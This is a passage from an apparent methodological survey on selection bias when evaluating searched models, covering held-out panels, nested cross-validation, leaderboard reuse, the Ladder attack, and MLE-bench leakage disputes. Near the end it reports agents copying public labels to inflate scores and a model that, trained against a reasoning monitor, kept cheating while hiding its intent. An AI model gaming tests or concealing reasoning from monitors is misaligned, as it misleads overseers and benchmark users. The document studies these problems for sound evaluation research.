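1. State the target, the measure that will stand in for it, and the product. If the product is a reward function, the final test needs new training runs. If it is one trained policy, new episodes are enough.
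2. Divide the seeds and test cases into three panels, one each for searching, re-evaluating and final testing.
3. Run the search on the first panel only.
4. Re-evaluate the top few candidates on the second panel.
5. Freeze one winner, including its code, its training length and the rule for choosing among versions of the policy saved during training.
6. Test the frozen winner once on the third panel, and report the result whatever it is.
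7. Take every baseline through the same steps with an equal search budget.
8. Report the search score beside the final score, with the number of candidates tried.

Step 5 has to cover the saved versions because if an evaluator uses the final panel to pick the best of twenty, the final score becomes another search score. Step 8 lets readers see how far the score fell between the search and the final panel, and judge how much to discount similar searches that report only the search score.

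Carvalho, Lourenço and Machado (2021), in *Evolving Learning Rate Optimizers for Deep Neural Networks*, prescribe a similar division for a system that evolves the rules by which a neural network adjusts its weights. The network trains on one dataset and is scored for fitness on a second. Because the evolved rules can adapt to the second dataset too, a separate "benchmark phase" compares them with standard rules on a third dataset that evolution never used. To save time, the fitness function repeats trials only for candidates that pass a minimum score. The benchmark phase tests far fewer candidates, so it can use a slower and more accurate measurement.

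### A budget for three stages

The 100-candidate search in Section 2 shows what each stage contributes. The candidates' true success rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the search tests each candidate on 100 episodes. Suppose the evaluator then runs the top five on 400 new episodes each, picks the one with the most successes over all 500 of its episodes, and tests it on another 400 new ones.

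| Stage | Episodes | Winner's expected score | Its expected true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, best of 100 | 10,000 | 68% | 59% |
| Re-evaluation, best of five | 2,000 | 63% | 61% |
| Final test of the frozen winner | 400 | 61% | 61% |

Re-evaluation finds a better winner, but the winner's score is still about 2 points too high. Most of the episodes are new, but the evaluator used them to choose among five finalists, so a finalist that was lucky in the second round was more likely to win. Leaving out the original 100 episodes would not solve this. If the five finalists were equally good, their highest score on the 400 new episodes would be nearly 3 points too high on average.

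A score is a selection score if the evaluator uses it to choose between candidates. If the evaluator had frozen the search's top candidate before running 400 new episodes on it, the result would have been an unbiased assessment of that candidate.

The final test uses only 3% of the episodes. For a frozen winner with a true success rate of 50%, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{400}} = 0.025,$$

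or 2.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 5 points either side. The difference between a winner and a baseline tested separately in this way has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a lead of 4 points would be weak evidence.

The 2.5-point standard error applies to a policy that the evaluator will not retrain. If a reward function's results vary by 15 points between seeds, as in Section 2, spreading the 400 episodes over twenty newly trained policies gives a standard error of about 4 points.

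### Equal search budgets

Fresh tests and equal budgets correct different faults in a comparison. Suppose the winner's true score is now 61%, and the baseline, configured only once, has a true score of 50%. A fresh test of both would show a real lead of about 11 points, and a user should prefer the winner. But it would not show that the new method searches better, because the baseline method might also have reached 61% after a hundred attempts.

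*Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) recommends tuning the proposed method and its baselines with the same budget and over the same range of settings. If the budget is running time, the hardware should also be comparable. A paper that reuses published settings should report their source and how they were tuned. If that information is missing, it is better to tune again.

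The baseline can also have the larger tuning budget. In one set of experiments, the published settings for IDAAC, a reinforcement learning algorithm, came from 810 training runs, while the automatic tuning methods had at most 64. One of those methods still had a better average rank than the published settings across three games, which is more impressive given its smaller budget.

### Nested cross-validation, step by step

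Small datasets often can't supply three separate panels. Nested cross-validation instead gives each example a turn in the final test, while keeping it out of the selection that it tests. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, applied it to simulated gene data with 40 samples, 20 from each of two classes, and 6,000 genes. One of their classifiers, called shrunken centroids, has a single setting that controls how many genes it uses. The procedure ran as follows:

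1. Set one of the 40 samples aside.
2. On the other 39, run ten-fold cross-validation for every value of the setting, and choose the value with the lowest error.
3. Train a classifier on all 39 with that value, and use it to classify the sample set aside.
4. Repeat until each sample has been set aside once. The share of wrong classifications is the nested estimate.
5. To produce the classifier for actual use, repeat the tuning on all 40 samples and train on all 40 with the chosen value.

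Ordinary tuning uses a single loop and reports the lowest cross-validation error. Varma and Simon tested this procedure on at least 1,000 simulated datasets in which no gene differed between the classes, so every classifier had a true error of 50%. The lowest cross-validation error averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids and 41.7% for a support vector machine with two tuned settings. For each method, it fell below 30% on about a fifth of the datasets. Unlike the studies that Ambroise and McLachlan criticised, these tests selected genes inside the cross-validation loop, so tuning was enough to produce the bias.

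On data with no real differences between the classes, the nested error estimate for shrunken centroids averaged 54.2%, slightly above the true error of 50%. Setting one sample aside leaves its class with 19 members against 20, which biases this kind of classifier towards the other class. That is a likelier cause than the one Varma and Simon give, training on 39 samples instead of 40, because a classifier is wrong half the time on such data however many samples it learns from. Their explanation is more plausible for a second test, in which ten genes did differ and the support vector machine had a nested estimate of 35.3% and a true error of 32.0%.

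Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, advise keeping the class proportions roughly equal in every fold, which rules out holding out one sample at a time. They also calculate that nested cross-validation with $K$ folds and $C$ settings trains $K^2C + K + 1$ models, including the final one. For ten folds and 100 settings, that is 10,011 models, compared with 1,001 for tuning alone.

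### What the nested estimate describes

Each round of the outer loop repeats the tuning and may choose a different setting. The average score therefore describes the whole selection procedure, applied to a dataset of nearly the same size, rather than the single winner it finally selects. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* likewise states that cross-validation in general estimates the error of the algorithm that builds a model. *Estimating misclassification error* warns against using cross-validation to estimate the error of a particular trained classifier.

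According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, the method is identical to what the statistician Stone had earlier called "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice".

For a reward search, nesting would mean running the entire search several times and testing each winner on seeds and cases that its own search had not used. This measures how good a reward function the method usually finds. A team that wants to publish one reward function instead needs to test that function many times, and one good winner is little evidence of what a second search would produce.

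Cross-validation can also overestimate error, which can hide the selection bias. Its models train on only part of the data, so they usually perform worse than the final model, while choosing the model with the lowest error makes the winner look better than it is. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, which studies models that predict chemical properties from molecular structure, describes how leaving out more data can make the two biases cancel. The amount to leave out depends on the data and the number of models tried, so an evaluator can't rely on the biases cancelling. Selection bias may be negligible when the search compares only a few stable models.

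### Shrinkage when no fresh data exist

If the search is over, the data are gone and repeating anything is too expensive, the evaluator can still correct the winning score with the shrinkage formula in Section 2, which pulls it towards the average. The formula requires the losing scores, so the evaluator must have kept them.

The formula assumes that the candidates' true qualities form a bell curve around a common average. An evolutionary search breaks this assumption, because later candidates descend from earlier winners and are probably better than the average of the whole run. Pulling a late winner's score towards that average therefore lowers it too much. The same happens to the score of a rare breakthrough that lies far outside the curve.

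A small search gives little information about how much the candidates truly differ. If eight scores have a standard deviation of 7.1 points and the noise is known to have a standard deviation of 5, the best guess is that half of the winner's lead over the average is real. But a 95% interval for the variance of the scores allows any share from none to almost 90%.

The noise estimate must also include luck in training, or the formula will correct the winner too little.

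### The bootstrap correction

Tsamardinos and colleagues' method starts with a table that cross-validation has already produced. It has one row for each example and one column for each setting, and each cell holds a prediction from a model that did not train on that example. The method then imitates selection many times:

1. Draw rows at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original table. About 63% of the original rows will appear at least once.
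2. Choose the setting with the lowest error on the rows drawn.
3. Record that setting's error on the rows left out.
4. Repeat a few hundred times and average the recorded errors.

The calculation requires no new model training. Tsamardinos and colleagues report that it estimates the bias about as well as nested cross-validation, and that its confidence intervals are accurate or slightly too wide. Like nested cross-validation, it describes the selection procedure, because the selected settings can differ between draws.

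It improves on an earlier shortcut by Tibshirani and Tibshirani, which compares the winner's error in each fold with the lowest error any setting achieved in that fold. With very small folds, some setting will nearly always be right, so the method doubles the winner's error and would turn an estimate of 70% into an impossible 140%.

The bootstrap assumes that the rows are independent and that repeating the final choice reproduces how selection worked. The second assumption is reasonable for a fixed list of settings. But an adaptive search would have tried different settings if its early scores had been different, and the table has no columns for those settings. The correction therefore accounts for choosing the winner but not for the optimiser's adaptation to the scores. *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* (2024) describes a version that needs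 less computation because it draws whole folds instead of single examples. With ten folds it has only ten rows to draw from, so it approximates the range of possible selections more coarsely.

The same calculation, applied to a table of scores for eight reward functions at fifty button positions, would correct for luck in the choice of positions. But if each reward function had trained only one policy, luck in that training run would affect all fifty of that function's scores, and redrawing the positions would not correct for it.

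### Inference on winners

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey's method accounts for the fact that readers see a score only because it won. A winning score must exceed the runner-up's, so if the scores are independent and normal, the winner's score follows a normal distribution with everything below the runner-up's score cut off. The corrected estimate is the true value for which the observed score would be the median of that distribution.

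Suppose a winner scored 63% with a standard error of 5 points. The corrected estimate is about 59% if the runner-up scored 60%, but about 46% if the runner-up scored 62%, because a much weaker candidate that won by luck would be expected to win narrowly. The 95% interval in the second case runs from below zero to about 70%, which is valid but too wide to be useful. Andrews and colleagues therefore also offer a hybrid method, which limits the extremes by combining this interval with one that covers all the candidates at once.

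Unlike shrinkage, the method needs no assumption about how true quality varies between candidates. It does assume that the scores are close to normal, that the evaluator knows their variances and correlations, and that the list of candidates did not depend on the scores. These assumptions can fail when there are few episodes or when the search is evolutionary. Like shrinkage and the bootstrap, the method does not correct the instrument gap.

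### Tuning seeds and test seeds in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning in a simulator usually has no fixed dataset to divide, so researchers divide the seeds instead. Eimer and colleagues measured what happens otherwise. They tuned PPO on Acrobot, a simulated task of swinging up a two-part arm, and then trained new policies with the chosen settings on ten unseen seeds. Random search competed with DEHB, an evolutionary method that uses short training runs to discard poor settings early. Each method had a budget of ten full training runs. Scores are costs, so lower is better:

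| Tuning method | Tuning seeds per setting | Score on tuning seeds | Score on test seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEHB | 1 | 70.6 | 341.3 |
| DEHB | 5 | 79.3 | 465.1 |
| Random search | 1 | 77.8 | 136.8 |
| Random search | 3 | 88.2 | 98.8 |
| Random search | 10 | 108.3 | 100.1 |

With one tuning seed, DEHB scored better than random search during tuning but much worse on the test seeds. DEHB's test score varied widely between tuning runs, with a standard deviation of 183, so the size of the reversal is uncertain. With three tuning seeds instead of one, random search did better on the test seeds, and its tuning score was a more reliable guide to its test score.

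More tuning seeds did not help DEHB. Eimer and colleagues suggest that averaging over more seeds makes the tuning problem harder. Lucky seeds also don't easily explain the gap with five seeds. In the standard version of Acrobot, the worst possible score is 500, so settings that average 465 on new seeds fail on almost all of them and would almost never do well on all five tuning seeds. Some other difference between the tuning and test runs may have contributed.

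The same problem appeared on tasks harder than Acrobot, where each method was tuned on five seeds and tested on ten others. The chosen settings often did much worse on the test seeds. In the game Bigfish, a method called PB2 did around five times worse. Eimer and colleagues warn that papers rarely report which seeds they used for tuning. A paper that reports its own method's score on the tuning seeds but the baseline's score on new seeds unfairly favors its own method, perhaps unintentionally.

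*Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows this advice. Each tuning run tries 200 settings on seeds numbered from 100,000 upwards, so that they can't overlap with the seeds used for the reported curves. The main comparisons use at least 1,000 seeds, which is practical for small problems but rarely for robot simulations.

The evaluator also has to hold back environments to test whether the settings are overfitted to particular instances, as well as whether they benefited from lucky seeds. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulates 10,000 experiments that choose settings on some of six environments and then evaluate them on all six with 250 seeds. The top-ranked algorithm varied more across experiments when settings were chosen on two environments than when they were chosen on three. It varied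 even more when the choice used only three seeds instead of 100. Testing with 250 seeds accurately measures the chosen settings, but it cannot correct a poor choice made from three noisy seeds.

### The cost of holding data out

With a simulator, generating held-out cases takes only computing time. With a fixed dataset, neither the search nor the final model can use the examples reserved for testing, which can make the product worse.

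Sauer and colleagues distinguish two ways to hold out test data. With a *temporary holdout*, the evaluator tests a model trained on part of the data, then trains the final model on everything. The estimate is slightly pessimistic because the final model, which is never tested, has learned from more data than the tested one. With a *permanent holdout*, the tested model is also the final one, so the estimate is unbiased, but the model is worse than it could have been with all the data. They recommend a permanent holdout only when data are plentiful or retraining would take too many resources.

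Reserving a further set for choosing among finalists leaves even less data for the search. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lévesque that tuned support vector machines on 118 datasets. Choosing the final setting on a separate selection set produced models that did worse on new data, apparently because the search had less data to work with. This is evidence against step 4 of the protocol when data are scarce, but not against the final test in step 6, which informs the evaluator about the winner without affecting which candidate wins. An evaluator with a few hundred examples may do best to skip the re-evaluation panel and use nested cross-validation, while one with a simulator can keep all three panels.

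Reshuffling, or drawing a new random split into training and validation data for every candidate, can also improve the choice without reserving more data. Researchers normally give all candidates the same split so that the comparison is fair. Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024) found in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* that reshuffling often selects a better candidate.

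Whether reshuffling helps depends partly on how candidates share noise. In Section 2, the shared noise moved every score equally and did no harm. But similar settings tend to make similar mistakes on the same validation examples, while very different settings do not, so a fixed split can make a whole region of poor settings look good together. New splits break up that pattern, so at least one of the good settings is likely to get a favourable score. However, they also mean that candidates are scored on different examples, which makes real differences harder to see. Nagler and colleagues' theory and simulations indicate that reshuffling helps when the best settings are nearly equal and the noise is only weakly shared, and hurts when a clear best region exists and similar settings share most of their noise.

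They tested this with random searches of 500 settings, using 500, 1,000 or 5,000 examples for each search and another 5,000 to measure the result. For models scored by ROC AUC, reshuffling a single 80/20 split brought the winner's performance close to that of five-fold cross-validation, while training one model per setting instead of five. Reshuffling had little effect on cross-validation, which already uses every example once to validate each candidate. It usually made results worse when the datasets were small and the score was log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. All the experiments used tables of data with two classes, so they do not show whether reshuffling would help a search over programs or reward functions.

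In Schneider and colleagues' analysis of the single-split searches scored by ROC AUC, reshuffling led to a better winner but made its validation score less accurate. The winner's true performance moved closer to the best in the search by about 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the gap between its validation score and its true performance widened by about 0.055.

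## What happens when the held-out test is consulted repeatedly

The procedure in Section 5 uses the final test panel once, but public benchmarks are rarely used only once. A team tests a model, changes it in response to the result and tests it again, and other teams build on whichever published model scored highest. Once a result influences what someone tries next, the test set is part of the search, even if nobody has trained on the test examples. The harm depends on how much each result reveals about the test set and how much it influences the next candidate.

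### A thousand candidates chosen in advance

Suppose an evaluator fixes a list of $k$ classifiers and then measures them all on the same $n$ test examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, says that the chance of one classifier's measured accuracy being more than $\varepsilon$ from its true accuracy is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The chance that this happens to at least one of the $k$ classifiers is at most $k$ times as large. Setting that product equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving gives

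$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 test examples and $\delta$ at 5%, the limits are:

| Classifiers fixed in advance | All measured accuracies within |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 points |

The limit holds for all the classifiers at once, so it also holds for the one with the best score. An evaluator could test a thousand classifiers, report the best score and still be within 2.3 points of its true value with 95% confidence, as long as the choice of which classifiers to test doesn't depend on the test results.

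### One choice that depends on the answers

A single adaptive step can break the guarantee. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a leaderboard attack that needs no knowledge of the task. In one version, a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and the attacker submits 1,000 sheets of random answers. Each sheet scores about 50%, give or take half a point. The attacker keeps every sheet that scored above 50%, reverses every answer on those that scored below 50%, and submits the majority answer to each question across all 1,000 sheets.

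After the reversals, each sheet is right on about 50.4% of the questions. That edge is tiny, but a vote of 1,000 sheets adds the edges together, and the final submission scores about

$$\Phi\!\left(0.8\sqrt{1000/10{,}000}\right) \approx 60\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution from Section 2. The attacker has learned nothing about the task and would still get 50% on new questions. The first 1,000 scores were all accurate to within the limit in the table. Only the last one is 10 points too high, because the attacker built that submission from the other scores.

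The formula fails here because it has to count every candidate that the attacker *might* have submitted, including those that other scores would have led to. A thousand above-or-below answers can lead to $2^{1000}$ different majority votes. Using that number raises the limit from 2.3 points to about 19. In general, the possible error after $k$ submissions grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$ when the answers guide the search, but only with $\sqrt{\ln k / n}$ when they don't.

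### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, designed a way to answer many adaptive questions from the same held-out data. The analyst never sees those data and can only send questions to a program, called Thresholdout:

1. The analyst asks for an average, such as a classifier's accuracy. The program calculates it on the training set and on the holdout.
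2. If the two results differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the training result. It adds a little random noise to this comparison.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout result with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

In step 2, the analyst learns only that the two results roughly agree. In step 3, the noise hides the influence of any single example, so the analyst can't fit a classifier to individual examples. This idea comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without exposing individuals. The number of holdout examples required grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but roughly with the square root of the number of times step 3 occurs.

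The researchers tested Thresholdout on artificial data with 10,000 examples in each set and 10,000 random features. The labels were also random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. An analyst who used an ordinary holdout set to help choose 500 features got a reported accuracy of over 63%. Thresholdout, with its threshold set to 4 percentage points, prevented this overfitting and gave an estimate accurate to within those 4 points.

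The method works best when training and holdout scores usually agree. A large neural network may score 100% on its training data and 90% on other data, so nearly every question would trigger step 3 and use up the budget. A second validation set could replace the training set, but this would require more data. The threshold also limits precision, since answers that may be off by 4 points are of little use when searching for half-point improvements.

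### The Ladder leaderboard

Blum and Hardt's own remedy protects only the best score so far, which is what a leaderboard displays. The organiser chooses a step size, such as 1 percentage point. The leaderboard changes only when a new submission beats the displayed best by more than one step, and it then shows the new score rounded to the nearest step. If the leaderboard shows 80%, a score of 80.6% leaves it unchanged, while a score of 81.3% raises it to 81%.

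This defeats the majority-vote attack. Out of 1,000 random sheets, one will soon score above 51% by luck and raise the display from 50% to 51%. The display will then change again only if a sheet scores above 52%, which is unlikely because that is four standard deviations above the average. The attacker therefore learns which one sheet did well and nothing useful about the other 999.

The theoretical guarantee is loose at this scale. For $k$ submissions and $n$ examples, it limits the error of the displayed best score to a constant times $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. With 1,000 submissions and 10,000 examples, that is about 12 percentage points times the constant. A second version of the Ladder replaces the fixed step with a statistical test of whether the new submission is significantly better than the previous best. Blum and Hardt ran this version on real submissions to a competition on Kaggle, a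 website that hosts machine-learning contests, and its ranking closely matched the official one.

An evolutionary search could not easily use a Ladder as its fitness function, because a search that has to rank 20 programs in every generation would usually receive the same score for all of them.

### ImageNet and Kaggle: little overfitting from reuse

Theory allows severe overfitting, but two large studies from 2019 found little of it in ordinary practice. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., introduced in Section 1) collected new test images for two datasets that researchers had reused for years, following the original collection procedures as closely as possible. On the new images, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points for ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.

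Each point of accuracy gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. If researchers had gradually fitted their models to the old images, the latest and most accurate models should instead have gained least on the new ones.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) attributes most of the ImageNet drop to how the new images were selected. Recht and colleagues had matched new images to old ones by the share of paid workers who agreed that an image fitted its label. That share is a noisy measurement, so an image that just reached the required level was often harder to classify than its share suggested. The paper estimates that correcting for this would reduce a drop of 11.7 points to about 3.6.

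Roelofs and colleagues' *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions. During a competition, Kaggle scores every submission on a public part of the test data. The final ranking uses a private part, whose scores contestants don't see until the end. Comparing the two sets of scores shows how much contestants fitted their models to the public part. The researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The clearer exceptions tended to be competitions with small test sets or with public and private parts that contained different kinds of data.

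Researchers have proposed several reasons why reusing a test set can cause less overfitting than expected. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found that image classifiers make the same mistakes far more often than their accuracies alone would imply. As with the near-copies in Section 2, luck raises the best score among a thousand such models much less than it would among a thousand independent ones. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) showed that attacks like the majority vote get weaker as the number of classes increases, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. People also tend to respond to a score by looking for a generally better method, which reveals very little about the test labels.

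### Does this apply to automated search?

These results describe human researchers and the models of the 2010s. The similarity explanation probably also applies to a search that makes small edits to one program, since most of its candidates will share their mistakes. The other explanations apply less well. Kaggle limits contestants' daily submissions, and contestants know that only the private score will count. An automated search can request thousands of scores and may keep a change that improves the score by a hundredth of a point, whatever the cause. Its candidates can also contain code written for particular cases, as some kernels in Section 4 did.

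*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) gives further reason for caution. In its experiment, a user sees only a coding agent's score on a labelled public file and repeatedly presses the agent for a higher one. Across 34 tasks and 13 agents, 403 runs raised the public score through shortcuts without improving a hidden score. Most of these agents copied the public labels into their predictions or trained on them. Stronger models did this more often, and it happened sooner under more pressure, but an explicit instruction not to use the labels mostly stopped it. The agents could read the labels, so the experiment does not measure what a search could learn from scores alone.

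Contest organisers can avoid relying on a repeatedly consulted test by generating a new one for the finalists, but only if new cases are easy to make. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 final evaluation question* describes a contest that scores submissions on 50 public and 50 private neural networks. At the end of the phase, each team chooses up to two submissions, and the organisers rerun them on a newly generated set of networks.

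### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some companies tested several private versions of a model there and published the rating of only the best. According to the paper, Meta tested 27 private versions in the months before it released Llama 4.

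This is the winner's curse from Section 2. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies received ratings 17 points apart, and other companies' models ranked between them.

Their second concern was instance fit. They estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the arena's data, while 83 models with public weights had together received about 30%. In their experiment, adding arena data to a model's training more than doubled its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark. The experiment did not measure the arena rating itself, and some of the gain may reflect answers that people really prefer.

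The arena's operators replied that some of the paper's figures were wrong, including the share of open models. They said that any provider could test versions before release, and that these tests help companies find the version users like best. That is a defense of using the tests to choose a version, but the published rating can still be inflated if it includes the votes used to make that choice. If a version won on 3,000 private votes and then received 9,000 new ones, a rating based on all 12,000 would keep about a quarter of the inflation, while one based only on the new votes would keep none. The operators later said that if a provider had tested many versions at once, they would mark its ratings as provisional until more votes had come in after release.

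New votes help only if users are voting on the released model. In April 2025, Meta's highly ranked Llama 4 entry turned out to be an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the public release. The arena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer and that they would update their rules.

### MLE-bench and the private test score

MLE-bench, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, tests AI agents on machine-learning work using 75 Kaggle competitions. It splits each competition's public training data into new training and test sets, grades the agent's predictions against the private test labels, and awards medals by comparing the result with the human leaderboard. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best system's medal rate rose from 17% of competitions in late 2024 to over 60% in early 2026.

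Teams run the benchmark on their own computers, so they also hold the private labels. The official checker shows an agent whether its file is valid but hides the score. A separate command, meant for final grading, returns the score and any medals. A team could connect that command to its search, deliberately or by mistake, and the grading report would not show it.

The dispute began with LoongFlow, an agent system that evolves a population of programs. In February 2026, hundredwz (2026) submitted its results on behalf of the developers in *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*. A commenter, citing LoongFlow's public code, objected that it graded every candidate against the private test answers and used the score as fitness. The commenter added that the team had previously acknowledged this. The system's paper, *LoongFlow* (2025), lists 14 gold medals on MLE-bench, but its account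 of that experiment does not specify which data were used to score the candidates.

MLE-bench's maintainers accepted the entry on 20 February. They then added a leaderboard column for known leakage and marked LoongFlow and another system, Disarray. They marked a system if its own developers had noted that it used leaked test information, so a blank meant only that the developers had not reported any, and was not evidence of a clean run. By late March, the maintainers had moved both systems to a separate table.

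Another user then complained, in a 23 March discussion that Jin and colleagues cite, that this separation was inconsistent. The user named two systems that had stayed on the main leaderboard, one of which was Baidu's FM Agent. According to the complaint, an evaluator in FM Agent's public code graded candidates on the private test, mapped the score to a range from 0 to 1, and added 1, 2 or 3 for a bronze, silver or gold medal. Any candidate with a medal would then outrank every candidate without one.

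The FM Agent team had said that its feedback came only from a separate validation set. *The FM Agent* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports medals in 43.56% of competitions but does not explain in its MLE-bench section which data guided the search. An evaluator in a public repository is evidence that such code existed, but it doesn't prove that the submitted runs used it, so the claim about FM Agent remains an allegation.

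The other system was KAPSO, listed on the leaderboard as Leeroo. Its developers disclosed the practice themselves. According to *KAPSO* (2026), a run ends after 24 hours, when its $200 budget is spent, or when the MLE-bench grader awards any medal. For a second benchmark, ALE-Bench, the paper describes a cleaner procedure, in which only the candidate with the highest public score goes on to the private evaluation.

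### How much can a stopping rule add?

Stopping at the first medal reveals far less about the test set than a fitness score would, but it directly raises the medal rate that the leaderboard reports. Suppose each of a system's submissions has a 20% chance of a medal. A system that submits one candidate, chosen on validation data, wins a medal in 20% of competitions. If submissions succeed or fail independently, a system that submits up to ten and stops at the first medal wins one in $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%, of competitions. The true effect would be smaller because submissions from one run face the same test examples and often share code.

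The rule distorts the estimate of accuracy less. If the agent uses the grader only to decide when to stop, the test results don't influence the content of any candidate, so the formula for candidates fixed in advance still applies. With 100 submissions and 10,000 test examples, every measured accuracy is within about 2 percentage points of the true accuracy at 95% confidence. But when many contestants have nearly equal scores, a much smaller difference can decide a medal.

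Using a continuous test score as fitness does more harm, because the score influences both which candidate wins and what the search tries next. Picking the winner by test score can inflate the result even without the second effect. On 1,000 test examples, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 0.95 points. If 100 candidates are equally good and the noise in their scores has a correlation of 0.75, the best score would be about 1.2 points too high.

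Nobody in the dispute measured how many medals came from test feedback. Rerunning the same system without it would have shown this. Comparing medal rates across systems can't isolate the effect, because the teams also differed in hardware, running time, language models and use of outside knowledge. Agents that follow the rules have a different problem, since *ScienceFlow* (2026) notes that gains on validation data may not carry over to the test and can misdirect the search.

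### Disclosure, verification and the pause

A case from the same spring shows how hard it is for outsiders to check a denial. In *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results*, BenMyoung submitted Cobra Agent and stated that it had chosen its submissions by cross-validation alone. A commenter later noticed that its validity check ran the full grading command instead of the official checker. The team replied that a wrapper discarded the output and that the agent saw only "valid" or "invalid". They said some runs had five or fewer checks and others had over 20. The published wrapper does return only those two answers, but the underlying code is private, so readers can't verify the rest of the team's account.

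Another commenter asked how Cobra Agent had scored between 0.855 and 0.861 in a competition where no other agent had exceeded 0.836 and a bronze medal required 0.853. Its method closely resembled the published first-place solution. The commenter did not allege misconduct and noted that a language model could have learned the method from public text during training.

Test information can also reach an agent through web searches and stored notes, which Jin and colleagues warn may contain the winning solutions to the competition the agent is trying to solve. Excluding the competition by name may not be enough. In one pair of mathematics competitions, a gold-medal program from the second reused code from the winner of the first, so notes on the second could reveal winning code from the first. Their benchmark therefore has 12 target competitions and 148 source competitions, and none of the sources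 could have been influenced by its target.

MLE-bench's maintainers paused new submissions in April 2026. Jin and colleagues reported in October that the pause was still in effect and gave concerns about leakage as one of the reasons. During the pause, warlockee (2026) submitted *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*, which claims 20 medals in 22 of the easier competitions from a single run and declares that no signal from the held-out test had reached the agent.

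However, those 22 competitions differ slightly from the official list. The submitters left out a competition on taxi fares, in which their run had won no medal, and said the grader was faulty. They also counted a gold medal from a competition outside the list. On the official 22, the result would be 19 medals, or 86%, unless the grader was at fault. Even if the agent never saw a test score, a person who changes the list of competitions after seeing the grades is also using the test to select.

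Some researchers now avoid the public leaderboard. *Praxist* (2026) compares only systems that its researchers ran themselves, on the same hardware and with the same grading code, because leaderboard entries follow different conventions. In Bespoke Labs' benchmark, the result at any point in the search is the hidden test score of the submission with the best validation score so far. This test score can fall as the search continues, which lets the evaluator detect overtuning, but the agent never sees the score and so cannot use it to correct course.

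### Selecting with a detector and training against it

Safety tests also lose value through reuse, but using a test to choose among finished models weakens it much less than training a model to pass it. Matt MacDermott made this argument in a 2025 post, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*. A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend, and a misalignment detector is any test meant to reveal this.

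In a hypothetical example, 20% of a developer's training runs produce a sound model. The detector passes 90% of sound models and 10% of unsound ones, so 26% of models pass ($0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1$), and 69% of those that pass are sound. If the developer keeps training models until one passes, that model still has a 69% chance of being sound, as long as the failures don't influence later runs.

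This kind of selection also has a limit. Keeping only the 26% of models that pass can make any type of model at most about four times ($1/0.26$) as common. If one training run in 10,000 produces a model that reliably deceives the detector, about one in 2,600 of the models that pass will be of that type. Training against the detector has no such limit. Because it rewards whatever passes, it can make a very rare type of model the usual result.

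At OpenAI, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used one language model to read another's written reasoning for signs that it was cheating on programming tasks (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*). When they added the monitor's verdict to the training reward, cheating declined at first. With enough training, the model went on cheating but stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning, so the monitor no longer caught it.

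Training against a detector can also remove real faults. Suppose that in the invented example, where 20% of the models were sound, training makes half of the unsound models sound and teaches the other half only to pass. Every model then passes, and 60% are sound. If training instead taught all the unsound models to pass without improving them, every model would still pass, but only 20% would be sound. The detector gives the same result in both cases, so the developer would need a different test to tell them apart.

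Revising the training method after every failed test is partway between using the test to select models and training against it. The detector's results influence the next model even though the detector isn't part of the reward. If these revisions raised the pass rate of unsound models from 10% to 60% and changed nothing else, the share of passing models that are sound would fall from 69% to 27%.

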